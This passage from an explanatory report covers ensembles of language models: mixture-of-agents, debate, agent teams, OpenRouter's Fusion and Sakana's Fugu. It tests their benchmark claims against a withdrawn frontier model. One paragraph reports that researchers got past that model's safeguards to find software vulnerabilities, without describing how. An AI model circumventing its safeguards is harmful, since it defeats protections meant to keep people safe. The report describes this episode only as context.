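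Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks with right and wrong answers, using three small models that specialised in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers each, with the general model, Qwen2-7B, as the synthesiser. Six answers from the relevant specialist beat every mixture on all three benchmarks. The margin over the best mixture was 0.1 points in general knowledge, 3.8 in programming and 0.8 in mathematics.

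To explain this, they measured the quality and diversity of about 70 sets of proposals on each benchmark. Quality, q, was the proposers' average accuracy. Diversity, d, was the Vendi score, which estimates how many really distinct answers a set contains. They then fitted the final accuracy t with a straight-line formula,

t = αq + βd + γ,

after rescaling q and d so that one unit meant one standard deviation. An extra unit of quality raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points, and an extra unit of diversity raised it by 1.4 to 2.8. Both help, but a developer usually gets more diversity by adding weaker models, and the loss of quality then tends to outweigh the gain. The exact balance depends on the pool, because these coefficients reflect how much quality and diversity happened to vary among mixtures of three particular models.

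Self-MoA also benefits from knowing the task in advance, which a real system may not. When Li and colleagues combined the three benchmarks and required one set of proposers for all of them, the best mixture scored 60.0% and six answers from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. The difference is tiny, and they picked the best mixture from 13 mixtures after seeing the results.

Many Self-MoA systems still use two models. WizardLM wrote the best proposals in the AlpacaEval test, but Qwen merged them. WizardLM does worse at merging. When it served as the synthesiser in Wang's two-layer mixture, the score fell from 61.3% to 52.9%. On general knowledge, where Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B scored about 66% each, Qwen reached 69.0% by merging six of its own answers and 71.3% by merging six of Llama's. An equal mix of the two models' answers scored 70.7%. A second model can therefore be useful, even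 if a pool of six models is excessive.

### Choosing proposers to suit the synthesiser

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, argue that proposers should be chosen for what they add to the rest of the team, including the synthesiser, rather than for accuracy or diversity. In their artificial example, the answer to a question is "yes" exactly when an odd number of three clues are "yes". The synthesiser knows one clue, and two proposers report the other two. Each report alone predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, and the two agree 90% of the time, so a developer looking for accuracy or variety would reject both proposers. But with both reports, the synthesiser can answer every question correctly. With two other proposers that are each right 80% of the time, it would answer only 80% correctly.

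Trying every possible team would take far too long, so model-first greedy builds a team one proposer at a time, using questions with known answers. Each proposer is a model paired with one of five prompts. In each round, for each candidate model, the method adds the model's answers to the current team's, runs the synthesiser on the combined answers, and measures its accuracy. It keeps the model that gives the highest accuracy, along with that model's best prompt, and repeats this until the team is full. With eight models, 400 questions and five places on the team, selection takes 8 × 400 × 5 = 16,000 synthesiser calls. That much computation would be worthwhile only if the developer had a large number of similar questions to answer.

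The results below are for the full pool of eight models. The mathematics questions came from competitions, and the causal questions had yes-or-no answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Causal reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best proposer alone | 50.4% | 80.3% | 65.7% |
| Synthesis of five answers from the most accurate model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Synthesis of one answer from each of eight models | 58.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
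| Synthesis of five answers chosen by model-first greedy | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| Synthesis of all 40 answers | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote over all 40 answers | 64.4% | 81.4% | 76.2% |

Model-first greedy did much better than Self-MoA's approach in mathematics and slightly better on the other two benchmarks. It was more consistent than the other ways of choosing proposers. But a weighted vote with no synthesiser came within a point of it in mathematics and beat it on the other two. The vote needs 40 answers instead of five, so careful selection mainly saves inference compute. Another method from the same paper uses less compute because it chooses proposers from their past answers alone, without calling the synthesiser. It scored 61.1%, 76.2% and 75.5% on the three benchmarks.

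In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the strongest model from the pool. For causal reasoning, they removed QwQ-32B, which scored 80.3% alone, and a team chosen from the remaining models scored 80.2%. This isn't clear evidence that ensembles can substitute for large training runs, because the remaining pool included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which probably took more compute to train than QwQ-32B.

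These tests cover only multiple-choice questions. The researchers turned the mathematics problems into five-option questions by adding random wrong numbers as options, and did not ask the models to reason step by step. Some of these models are built to reason at length, so one of them, used normally, might well beat the whole ensemble.

### What debate adds to a vote

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds, and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that a vote taken before the discussion beat one taken after it, and that longer debates did worse still. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks on the first vote, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five, below the 72.1% for a single answer. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.4% to 69.3% and then 67.6%.

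In their explanation, each model's belief is a tally of evidence for each possible answer. The model picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's tally, and adds one point to an answer's tally each time it sees another model give that answer. Suppose the right answer has 6 of a model's 10 points. If five other models hold the same belief, on average three of them will give the right answer and two a wrong one. The right answer then has 9 points out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular debate can drift towards or away from the truth, but the expected belief stays where it started. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

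In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual models did stay roughly flat from round to round, but the final vote got worse, presumably because models that have read the same answers make more of the same mistakes. The proof assumes that models count their peers' answers without weighing the arguments. If sound arguments persuaded more often than bad ones, debate would raise accuracy.

Choi and colleagues tested how much that could help by using the answer key to stop models from abandoning right answers. Accuracy rose to about 83%. A version that a real system could run, in which models sometimes adopt the majority's answer, reached about 76%, just short of the vote taken before any debate. They found one exception, on medical questions. When each copy played a different role, such as doctor or psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the first vote.

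The rule for choosing a debate's final answer also affects performance. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting rules improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks and that requiring consensus improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

### Teams that divide the work

Larger agent teams can split up a job as well as discuss it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks that require many steps and the use of tools. In the simplest team, agents work independently and a program joins their outputs. In the others, an orchestrator directs the agents, the agents message one another, or both. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 260 combinations of model, task and team, all with the same tools and prompts. Averaged over everything, using a team changed performance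 by −0.3%, but the results varied enormously by task:

| Task | Single agent | Best type of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

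Financial analysis splits into parts, so one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. But crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. Teams of agents assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which produced a lot of messages and no useful work.

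Even in finance, most of the gain came without interaction between agents. Independent agents, which never communicated, improved on the single agent by 57%, and adding an orchestrator raised the improvement to 80.8%. The study did not test voting over several complete attempts by one agent, which might also have produced some of the remaining gain.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This would make teams most useful to people with weaker models, who are also the most interested in replacing training compute. But the threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and two of the six benchmarks used just 20 tasks each. The comparison also doesn't fully equalise compute, because teams and single agents had the same total number of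 steps but teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, by the paper's own measure of overhead. Tran and Kiela equalised reasoning tokens and found almost no advantage for teams.

The study reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centrally directed teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, while the share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

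### How synthesis fails

A synthesiser can make good answers worse. In Li's experiments, Qwen2-7B scored 68.4% when it merged six answers from the mathematics specialist, which scored 69.6% alone. In the mathematics tests by Zhang and colleagues, merging five answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered accuracy from roughly 50% to 35%. Choi and colleagues tested a debate in which a central model merged all the models' answers in each round. With Qwen, this debate scored between 43% and 55% on simple arithmetic, while a plain vote over the first answers scored 99%.

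It is hard to tell in advance which model will synthesise well, so a developer has to test each candidate in that role. Aya Expanse 32B was the weakest of the eight models at mathematics, scoring about 25% alone, yet it scored 65.8% when it merged all 40 answers. AceReason scored about 38% alone but only 31.3% when it merged the same 40 answers.

Weak proposals can lower a capable synthesiser's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, AceReason scored about 52% alone but about 40% after reading answers from five models whose own accuracy ranged from roughly 34% to 58%. It scored about 45% when told how accurate each model was. Putting the strongest models' answers last gave 40.6%, against 38.5% for putting them first. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a second model's answers after 30 from Qwen2-7B. Answers from an equally good model raised accuracy by about two points, and those from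 a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

More answers also take up more of the synthesiser's context, the text it can process at once. Gemma 2's context holds 8,192 tokens, which limited Li and colleagues to four answers at a time. They therefore merged a few answers, then merged the result with the next few, and so on. This worked about as well as processing all the answers together, but going from 6 to 30 answers did not steadily improve accuracy with either method.

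Models can lose facts even when all the input fits in their context window. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) planted facts in a network of agents and tracked whether they reached the end. Where several agents reported to one, 47 of 90 failures across four models were cases in which that agent had received the missing fact and left it out. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) let a synthesiser search through eight attempts at a research task, then classified cases where it failed although at least one attempt was right. On the two benchmarks with more than a handful of such cases, the synthesiser had usually found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it (68% of 19 cases and 58% of 45). Plausible wrong attempts misled it in only about one case in nine.

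A wrong majority is more dangerous when the synthesiser decides by majority vote. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a team of agents that had to determine whether a patient's brain ventricles were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly answered that they were, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents answered that they were normal. The synthesiser acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but adopted the other two agents' answer because they were the majority.

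Synthesis can still do better than a vote when the right answer is outvoted, since a vote never recovers it. With four agents, the synthesiser in *PoTRE* (2026) recovered the right answer in 22% to 41% of such cases, depending on the model. AgentAuditor, described in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), examines the agents' reasoning more closely and recovered the right answer in 65% of them on school mathematics and 82% on AMC competition problems.

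But a synthesiser that can overrule a wrong majority will sometimes overrule a right one. AgentAuditor did so on 2.7% of the school mathematics problems and 8.3% of the AMC problems where the majority was correct. Suppose the majority is right on 90% of questions and only a minority is right on another 5%. At the AMC rates, the system would correct about 4 wrong answers in every 100 questions but introduce about 7.5 new errors, so a plain majority vote would be more accurate. At the school mathematics rates, it would correct 3.3 and introduce 2.4.

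## Testing a claim of frontier performance: Fusion and Fugu in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its most powerful public model three days after releasing it. Two companies soon offered combinations of other models as equivalents, and both published scores comparing their combinations with the withdrawn model. These comparisons were an unusually direct test of whether a combination of models can substitute for a frontier model of the same date.

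### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the order the government's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models.

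The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

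The order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and both of the supposed substitutes for Fable 5 used it.

### How Fusion works

OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, had launched a service called Fusion at the end of May. Fusion sends a question to a panel of models at once, and each can search the web and read pages. A judge model then reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict one another, what they cover only partly, and which points appear in only one. A synthesiser then writes the final answer from this analysis. The design is close to a two-layer mixture-of-agents with a separate step for comparing the answers. A Fusion call often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one.

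In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas compared panels with single models on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity AI. The tasks cover ten areas, including law, medicine and finance. Each has about 39 criteria, roughly half on factual accuracy and the rest on depth, presentation and citations. Some criteria have negative weights, so an answer loses points for dangerous medical advice, for example. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer three times.

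| System | Final answer written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | Fable 5 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3% |
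| GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | Kimi K2.6 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% |

The panel of three cheap models scored within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost. Thomas attributes results like this to the diversity of the models.

### Where the cheap panel's score came from

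The best member of the cheap panel, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 60.3% alone, so fusion added 4.4 points. But Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large commercial models, wrote the panel's final answers. A developer building this system from scratch would have to train Opus as well as the three cheap models.

Diversity explains less of the gain than Thomas suggests. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when Fusion had it merge two of its own drafts, which put it slightly above both the cheap panel and Fable 5. Replacing one of those drafts with one from GPT-5.5 added another 2.1 points. About three quarters of the Opus and GPT-5.5 pair's gain over Opus alone was therefore possible without a second model. Self-MoA similarly beat a mixture of six proposers with only one.

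The table has no row for Fable 5 fused with itself. If Fable 5 gained as much from self-fusion as Opus did, it would score 72% and lead the table. It might well gain less, since a stronger first draft leaves less to improve, but the 69.0% for Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret without that score.

Research reports also suit this method unusually well because they can earn partial credit, unlike a mathematics problem with one correct answer. A report earns credit for each criterion it meets, so a synthesiser can combine facts from different drafts. If each of two drafts independently meets a criterion 60% of the time, at least one of them meets it 84% of the time, and the synthesiser only has to keep the right passage.

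Every model had the same tools, in panels and alone, which removes one common source of unfairness. Each run had a fixed limit on tool calls, but Thomas does not say whether the members of a panel shared it. If each had its own limit, a panel of three could run three times as many searches as Fable 5 alone, and part of the panel's score would come from the extra searching. Thomas also suspects that the limit held Opus 4.8 back, because it seems to do better with more tool use.

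### The seven missing tasks

Fable 5's content filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks. Thomas excluded these tasks, so both scores that involve Fable 5 are averages over 93 tasks, while every other score covers all 100. Counting the seven as zeros would lower Fable 5's score from 65.3% to 60.7%, well below the cheap panel's score. Fable 5 would have stayed ahead of the panel if it had averaged more than 57% on those seven tasks.

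Scoring the blocked questions as zero makes some sense for a customer who needs an answer, but it is a poor measure of what a large training run achieves, because a filter stopped the model from answering. A customer could also have let Opus 4.8 answer those questions. If Opus had scored its usual 58.8% on them, the combined score would have been 64.8%, practically the same as the cheap panel's.

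Other testers faced the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

Thomas gives no margins of error either. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 100 tasks has a standard error of 2 points. Comparing systems on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the differences between Fable 5, the cheap panel and the self-fused Opus are too small to rank them.

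### A cheap panel with a cheap synthesiser

OpenRouter had also tested the cheap panel before Fable 5 came out. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported on May 29 that the three cheap models scored 63.8% when one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the final answer. GPT-5.5 scored 60.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.3%. The panel included no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so this result comes closest to substitution.

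OpenRouter discovered that models searching the web were finding DRACO's grading rubric, so it blocked the sites that hosted the rubric. The June post says that all its results come from after this change. The May post does not mention the problem, so some of its answers may have benefited from the rubric.

The scores of two cheap models also jumped between the posts. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 40.6% to 60.3% and Kimi K2.6 from 27.3% to 53.7%, while GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models hardly changed. Blocking the rubric can't explain a rise, and Thomas doesn't explain it. More oddly, the panel gained only 0.9 points, although two of its members had improved so much and Opus 4.8 had taken over the writing. Perhaps DeepSeek and Kimi had gathered good material in May but failed to turn it into finished reports, a failure the synthesiser could repair. Or the rubric may have inflated the panel's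 May score.

There seems to be no independent replication. vLLM's *Beyond One Model*, which introduces a similar feature in a competing open router, repeats the June scores, attributes them to OpenRouter and calls for a larger public evaluation. OpenRouter itself says Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable. DRACO has no tasks that require long sequences of dependent steps, which is where Thomas says Fable 5 does best.

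### How Fugu picks a model

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded by two former Google researchers, launched its own multi-model system, Fugu, on June 22. Fusion follows the same steps for every question, whereas Fugu uses an orchestrator, a language model that Sakana trained to decide which other models to call. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. The basic one, also called Fugu, picks one worker model for each input, while Fugu-Ultra plans work for several worker models.

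Fugu's orchestrator reads the input and chooses a worker without generating any text, so choosing takes little time. As a language model processes its input, its network computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises what it has read. Sakana added a small component, the selection head, that turns this list into one score per worker, and the system uses the scores to decide which worker to call.

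Sakana trained only the selection head and a small part of the rest of the network. A weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V set directions and the diagonal matrix Σ scales each direction. For selected matrices, Sakana adjusted only Σ.

The training questions had known answers. Sakana ran every worker on each question several times and calculated its average reward r̄, which for right-or-wrong questions is the share of correct answers. It then turned the averages into target probabilities with a softmax:

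p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. With τ = 0.1, their targets are 73%, 27% and 0.1%. With τ = 1, they are 42%, 38% and 21%. Training moves the selection head's probabilities towards these targets. A target that simply named the best worker would treat the second and third workers as equally bad choices, although one of them is nearly as good as the first.

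Single questions do not show how a worker behaves in a long job, where it has to edit files, run programs and react to errors. Sakana therefore added a second stage of training on complete tasks from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, where the only reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. It used an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES, which starts from the current settings θ and creates a population of random variants,

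θ₍ₖ₎ = θ + σDz₍ₖ₎,

where z is random noise, σ sets the overall size of the changes and D scales them for each setting. Each variant runs complete tasks, and the method averages the most successful ones, giving the best more weight, to produce the next θ. It never has to work out which decision in a long job caused the failure. Testing so many variants would be hopeless for a whole language model, but Fugu has very few adjustable settings.

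Fugu can switch models partway through a task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, it switched between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, often calling Opus to debug at critical moments.

### How Fugu-Ultra plans a workflow

Fugu-Ultra's orchestrator writes a text plan of up to five steps. Each step includes an instruction, the worker that should carry it out, and an access list of the earlier steps whose results that worker may read. This format can describe many arrangements. For example, three steps with empty access lists produce three independent attempts, and adding a fourth step that can read all three makes the plan a mixture-of-agents.

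Sakana trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. A plan earns 0 if the program cannot read it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. For each question, the orchestrator writes a group of plans, and training compares each plan's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their values of A are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes plans like the first more likely and plans like the last less likely.

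Workers see one another's actions only where the access list allows it. Without this rule, the other workers tend to repeat the approach of the first one to act, a failure that Sakana calls orchestration collapse. But workers can see what happened in earlier rounds of the same conversation, so they don't have to rediscover every file.

In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 built a server for software packages and reported that it worked. Fugu-Ultra then prompted Opus 4.8 to list the risks. Opus found that GPT-5.5's check had reached a leftover server process, not the new one, and GPT-5.5 used this finding to finish the job correctly. Fugu-Ultra also chooses a synthesiser for each question, which should help because models differ so much in how well they merge answers.

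### Fugu's June results

Sakana compared both versions with three members of the pool, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT) |
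| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus) |
| CharXiv (reading charts) | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus, GPT) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT) |
| MRCR v2 (finding text in long documents) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |
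| Average | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.8 |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three members on seven benchmarks, tied the best member on one and trailed the best member on three. Its average was almost four points higher than that of GPT-5.5, the best single member at 70.5. Using the best member for each benchmark would have produced about 60% of that lead. The rest, roughly a point and a half, required finer choices between models or real cooperation among them. The basic Fugu did worse on average than picking the best member for each benchmark, mainly because it scored ten points lower than Opus on SWE-Bench Pro.

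Even this small advantage is uncertain, because Sakana ran its own systems but took most of the rival scores from developers and public leaderboards. Its largest lead was on LiveCodeBench, where it patched the grading program to stop it from rejecting certain correct solutions. The rival scores came from another company's tests. If those tests lacked the same fix, part of the 4.7-point lead comes from the fix. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where Sakana ran the rival models itself, the lead was 2.4 points.

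Sakana does not report how well Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would do with several attempts and a synthesiser. This is an obvious comparison to make, because Opus gained 6.7 points on DRACO by merging its own drafts. Fugu-Ultra could use up to five steps per plan, with unlimited tool use in each step on longer tasks, so comparing it with a single model's ordinary score does not hold inference compute equal.

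Sakana also described Fugu-Ultra as level with Fable 5 and with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. NDTV quotes Fugu-Ultra at 93.2 and Fable 5 at 89.8 on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, it quotes Fugu-Ultra at 95.5 and Mythos Preview at 94.6, a gap of about two of the test's 198 questions. Fable 5 did better on Humanity's Last Exam, where *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives it 53%, three points above Fugu-Ultra, even though it refused 9% of the questions. The two models may not have been tested in exactly the same way.

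### Outside the benchmarks

The technical report also describes tasks on which Sakana ran every system with identical settings. In one, an agent spent about 14 hours repeatedly editing and testing a program that trains a small language model, to lower the trained model's prediction error, measured in bits per byte. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 over three runs, and the best single model reached 0.9781. The standard deviation of Fugu-Ultra's runs was 0.0019, nearly three times the difference between the two scores, so the result is no evidence of an advantage.

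Fugu-Ultra did much better at working out the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose writing is scattered across the page. Each system wrote a program to predict the order and improved it over many rounds of search. On 25 pages that an expert had marked, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.642 for the best single model. The basic Fugu scored 0.473. Sakana chose and graded these tasks itself.

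Early users were less impressed. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their reactions the day after the launch. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and the results fell short of Fable's. Another user got a program that was "notably worse than GPT 5.5" and needed seven or eight rounds of corrections. Several users praised its code reviews. In one comparison, Fugu-Ultra built a simple game in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the tester preferred Opus's game. These are anecdotes, and some of the complaints concern speed and usage limits more than ability. But they seem to be the only outside tests of Fugu available, and they don't support the claim that it matched Fable 5 in everyday use.

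### The pools after June

Sakana AI has updated Fugu several times. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, published by the company in July, reports gains of up to 7.9 points after the latest frontier models were added to the pool. Sakana says this version beat Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning without having Fable 5 in the pool. A specialised version, described in Sakana's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, scored 86.9% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym. Sakana calls this result comparable to those of GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview.

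In September, Sakana AI released a low-cost version, Fugu Max, and a new flagship, Fugu Ultra v2. According to the company's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), Fugu Max draws on its largest pool of models so far, including many open and specialised ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron family. It costs $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. It had the best overall score on six benchmarks among models in a similar price range. Sakana describes it as "within striking distance of elite models", so even by the company's own account it does not match them.

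The claim for Fugu Ultra v2 is stronger. It had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, even though its pool excluded Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One of the five, SWEFish, is an internal Sakana benchmark. On Chartography, which tests the interpretation of charts and other visual data, Fugu scored 48.3, against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. Fugu may have this large lead because one unnamed member of its pool is very good at reading charts, or because it used tools that the others lacked. The announcement includes neither the pool members' individual scores nor a list of the tools each system had.

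Whether these systems can substitute for large training runs depends largely on which models are in their pools. OpenRouter names every model on its panels. Sakana named three workers in June and said that they belonged to a larger pool. In September it named the models that Ultra v2 excluded, but not the ones it contained. Sakana describes the pool as "open and specialized models". The result would be strong evidence for substitution if every model in the pool had taken far less compute to train than Fable 5. But the list of exclusions does not mention Opus 5 or OpenAI's other large models, so the pool may include them.

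Neither company gives a training-compute figure for any member of its pools or for the frontier models it compares them with, so nobody can calculate whether a pool saved training compute, or how much. The June versions of Fugu drew on three large commercial models, each from a different leading developer. Most of the Fusion panels did too, and the cheap June panel needed one of these models as its synthesiser.

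Sakana also promoted Fugu as protection against losing access to a model, and its technical report promises frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". That seems too strong, because the pool is built around Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three come from US companies, so the US government could restrict them too. Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*, says customers can exclude particular providers, and a pool can survive losing one member. But as The Decoder points out, Fugu's options shrink if several top providers restrict access at once.

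### Has the single model lost the frontier?

Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher who previously worked at DeepMind, drew a much larger conclusion from Fusion's results. In his June essay *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, he predicts that networks of models will permanently beat any single model on ability, speed and cost.

Trask mainly argues that models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when the models are combined with suitable weights. Trask says that machine-learning conferences once banned ensembles from competing for the best scores because they won so reliably. Six months before the essay, a combination that Trask built scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Trask also argues that frontier companies cannot regain the lead, because whenever one trains a stronger model, the network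 can add it and become stronger still. Trask calls this the Hydra effect and compares it to the early internet, which absorbed each new mainframe.

If a new model joins a pool, an ideal selector can never do worse than that model, since it could always return the model's answer. The Hydra effect is therefore close to a logical truth about ideal pools. But real selectors and synthesisers often do worse than the best member, and even an ideal selector cannot correct errors that every member shares.

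LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports a small test in which the pool included a frontier model. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to different models, gave 21 Terminal-Bench tasks to Fable 5 alone and to a combination of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, with Fable 5 as the synthesiser. Fable 5 alone solved nine tasks and the combination solved 14, at a 36% higher total cost. Seven tasks were solved by only one of the two systems, and the combination solved six of those. If neither system were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. LiteLLM acknowledges that one run on 21 tasks only suggests a direction. The test also did not include Fable 5 fused with itself.

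That missing test matters for Trask's prediction because a frontier company can run its own model several times and merge the answers. Trask cites Opus fused with itself as one cheap way to reach Fable 5's level, but that system uses one company's model and no network. If most of the benefit comes from extra inference compute, Anthropic and OpenAI can get it too, including with models they haven't released.

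Trask concedes that a network takes longer to start answering, but says it then produces text as fast as a single model. This is fair for a single long answer, but an agent has to wait again at every step. In LiteLLM's test, the typical step took 30 seconds with the combination and 6 seconds with Fable 5 alone. The combination needed fewer than half as many steps, but the typical task still took eight minutes instead of five.

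A more serious weakness in the cost argument is that someone still has to pay for training. Trask notes that open models are cheap because users pay only for inference, while the developers give the training away. Trask also says that combining models pools the data, compute and talent behind them. That is a good reason to expect better answers, but it also means that the pool depends on all those training runs. Sakana, for example, credits Fugu's improvement in July to the newer frontier models in its pool, which other companies had trained. If those companies stopped making better models, an orchestrator could still find better ways to combine the old ones, but it would lose a major source of its progress so far.

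The network also needs permission to use its member models. For most of June, no outside pool could include Fable 5, whatever its operator was willing to pay. A reader of Trask's essay asked what would happen if the closed providers prohibited customers from blending their models with others. The pool would then have to rely on open models, and the reader doubted that those would keep up if the large companies also stopped others from training on their models' outputs.

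The single models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since risen to the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong also tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of either model with Fusion or Fugu, so Trask's prediction remains untested against the strongest models of late 2026.

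## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

The Fusion and Fugu tests could not show how much training compute a pool replaces, but researchers have measured the trade-off using board games, small models and outside estimates of training compute. The results are easiest to compare as an exchange rate, the factor by which inference compute must rise to keep performance the same when training compute is cut tenfold. Most estimates fall between about 4 and 30, but one is much higher, for repeated sampling on tasks where answers are easy to check.

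### Curves of equal performance

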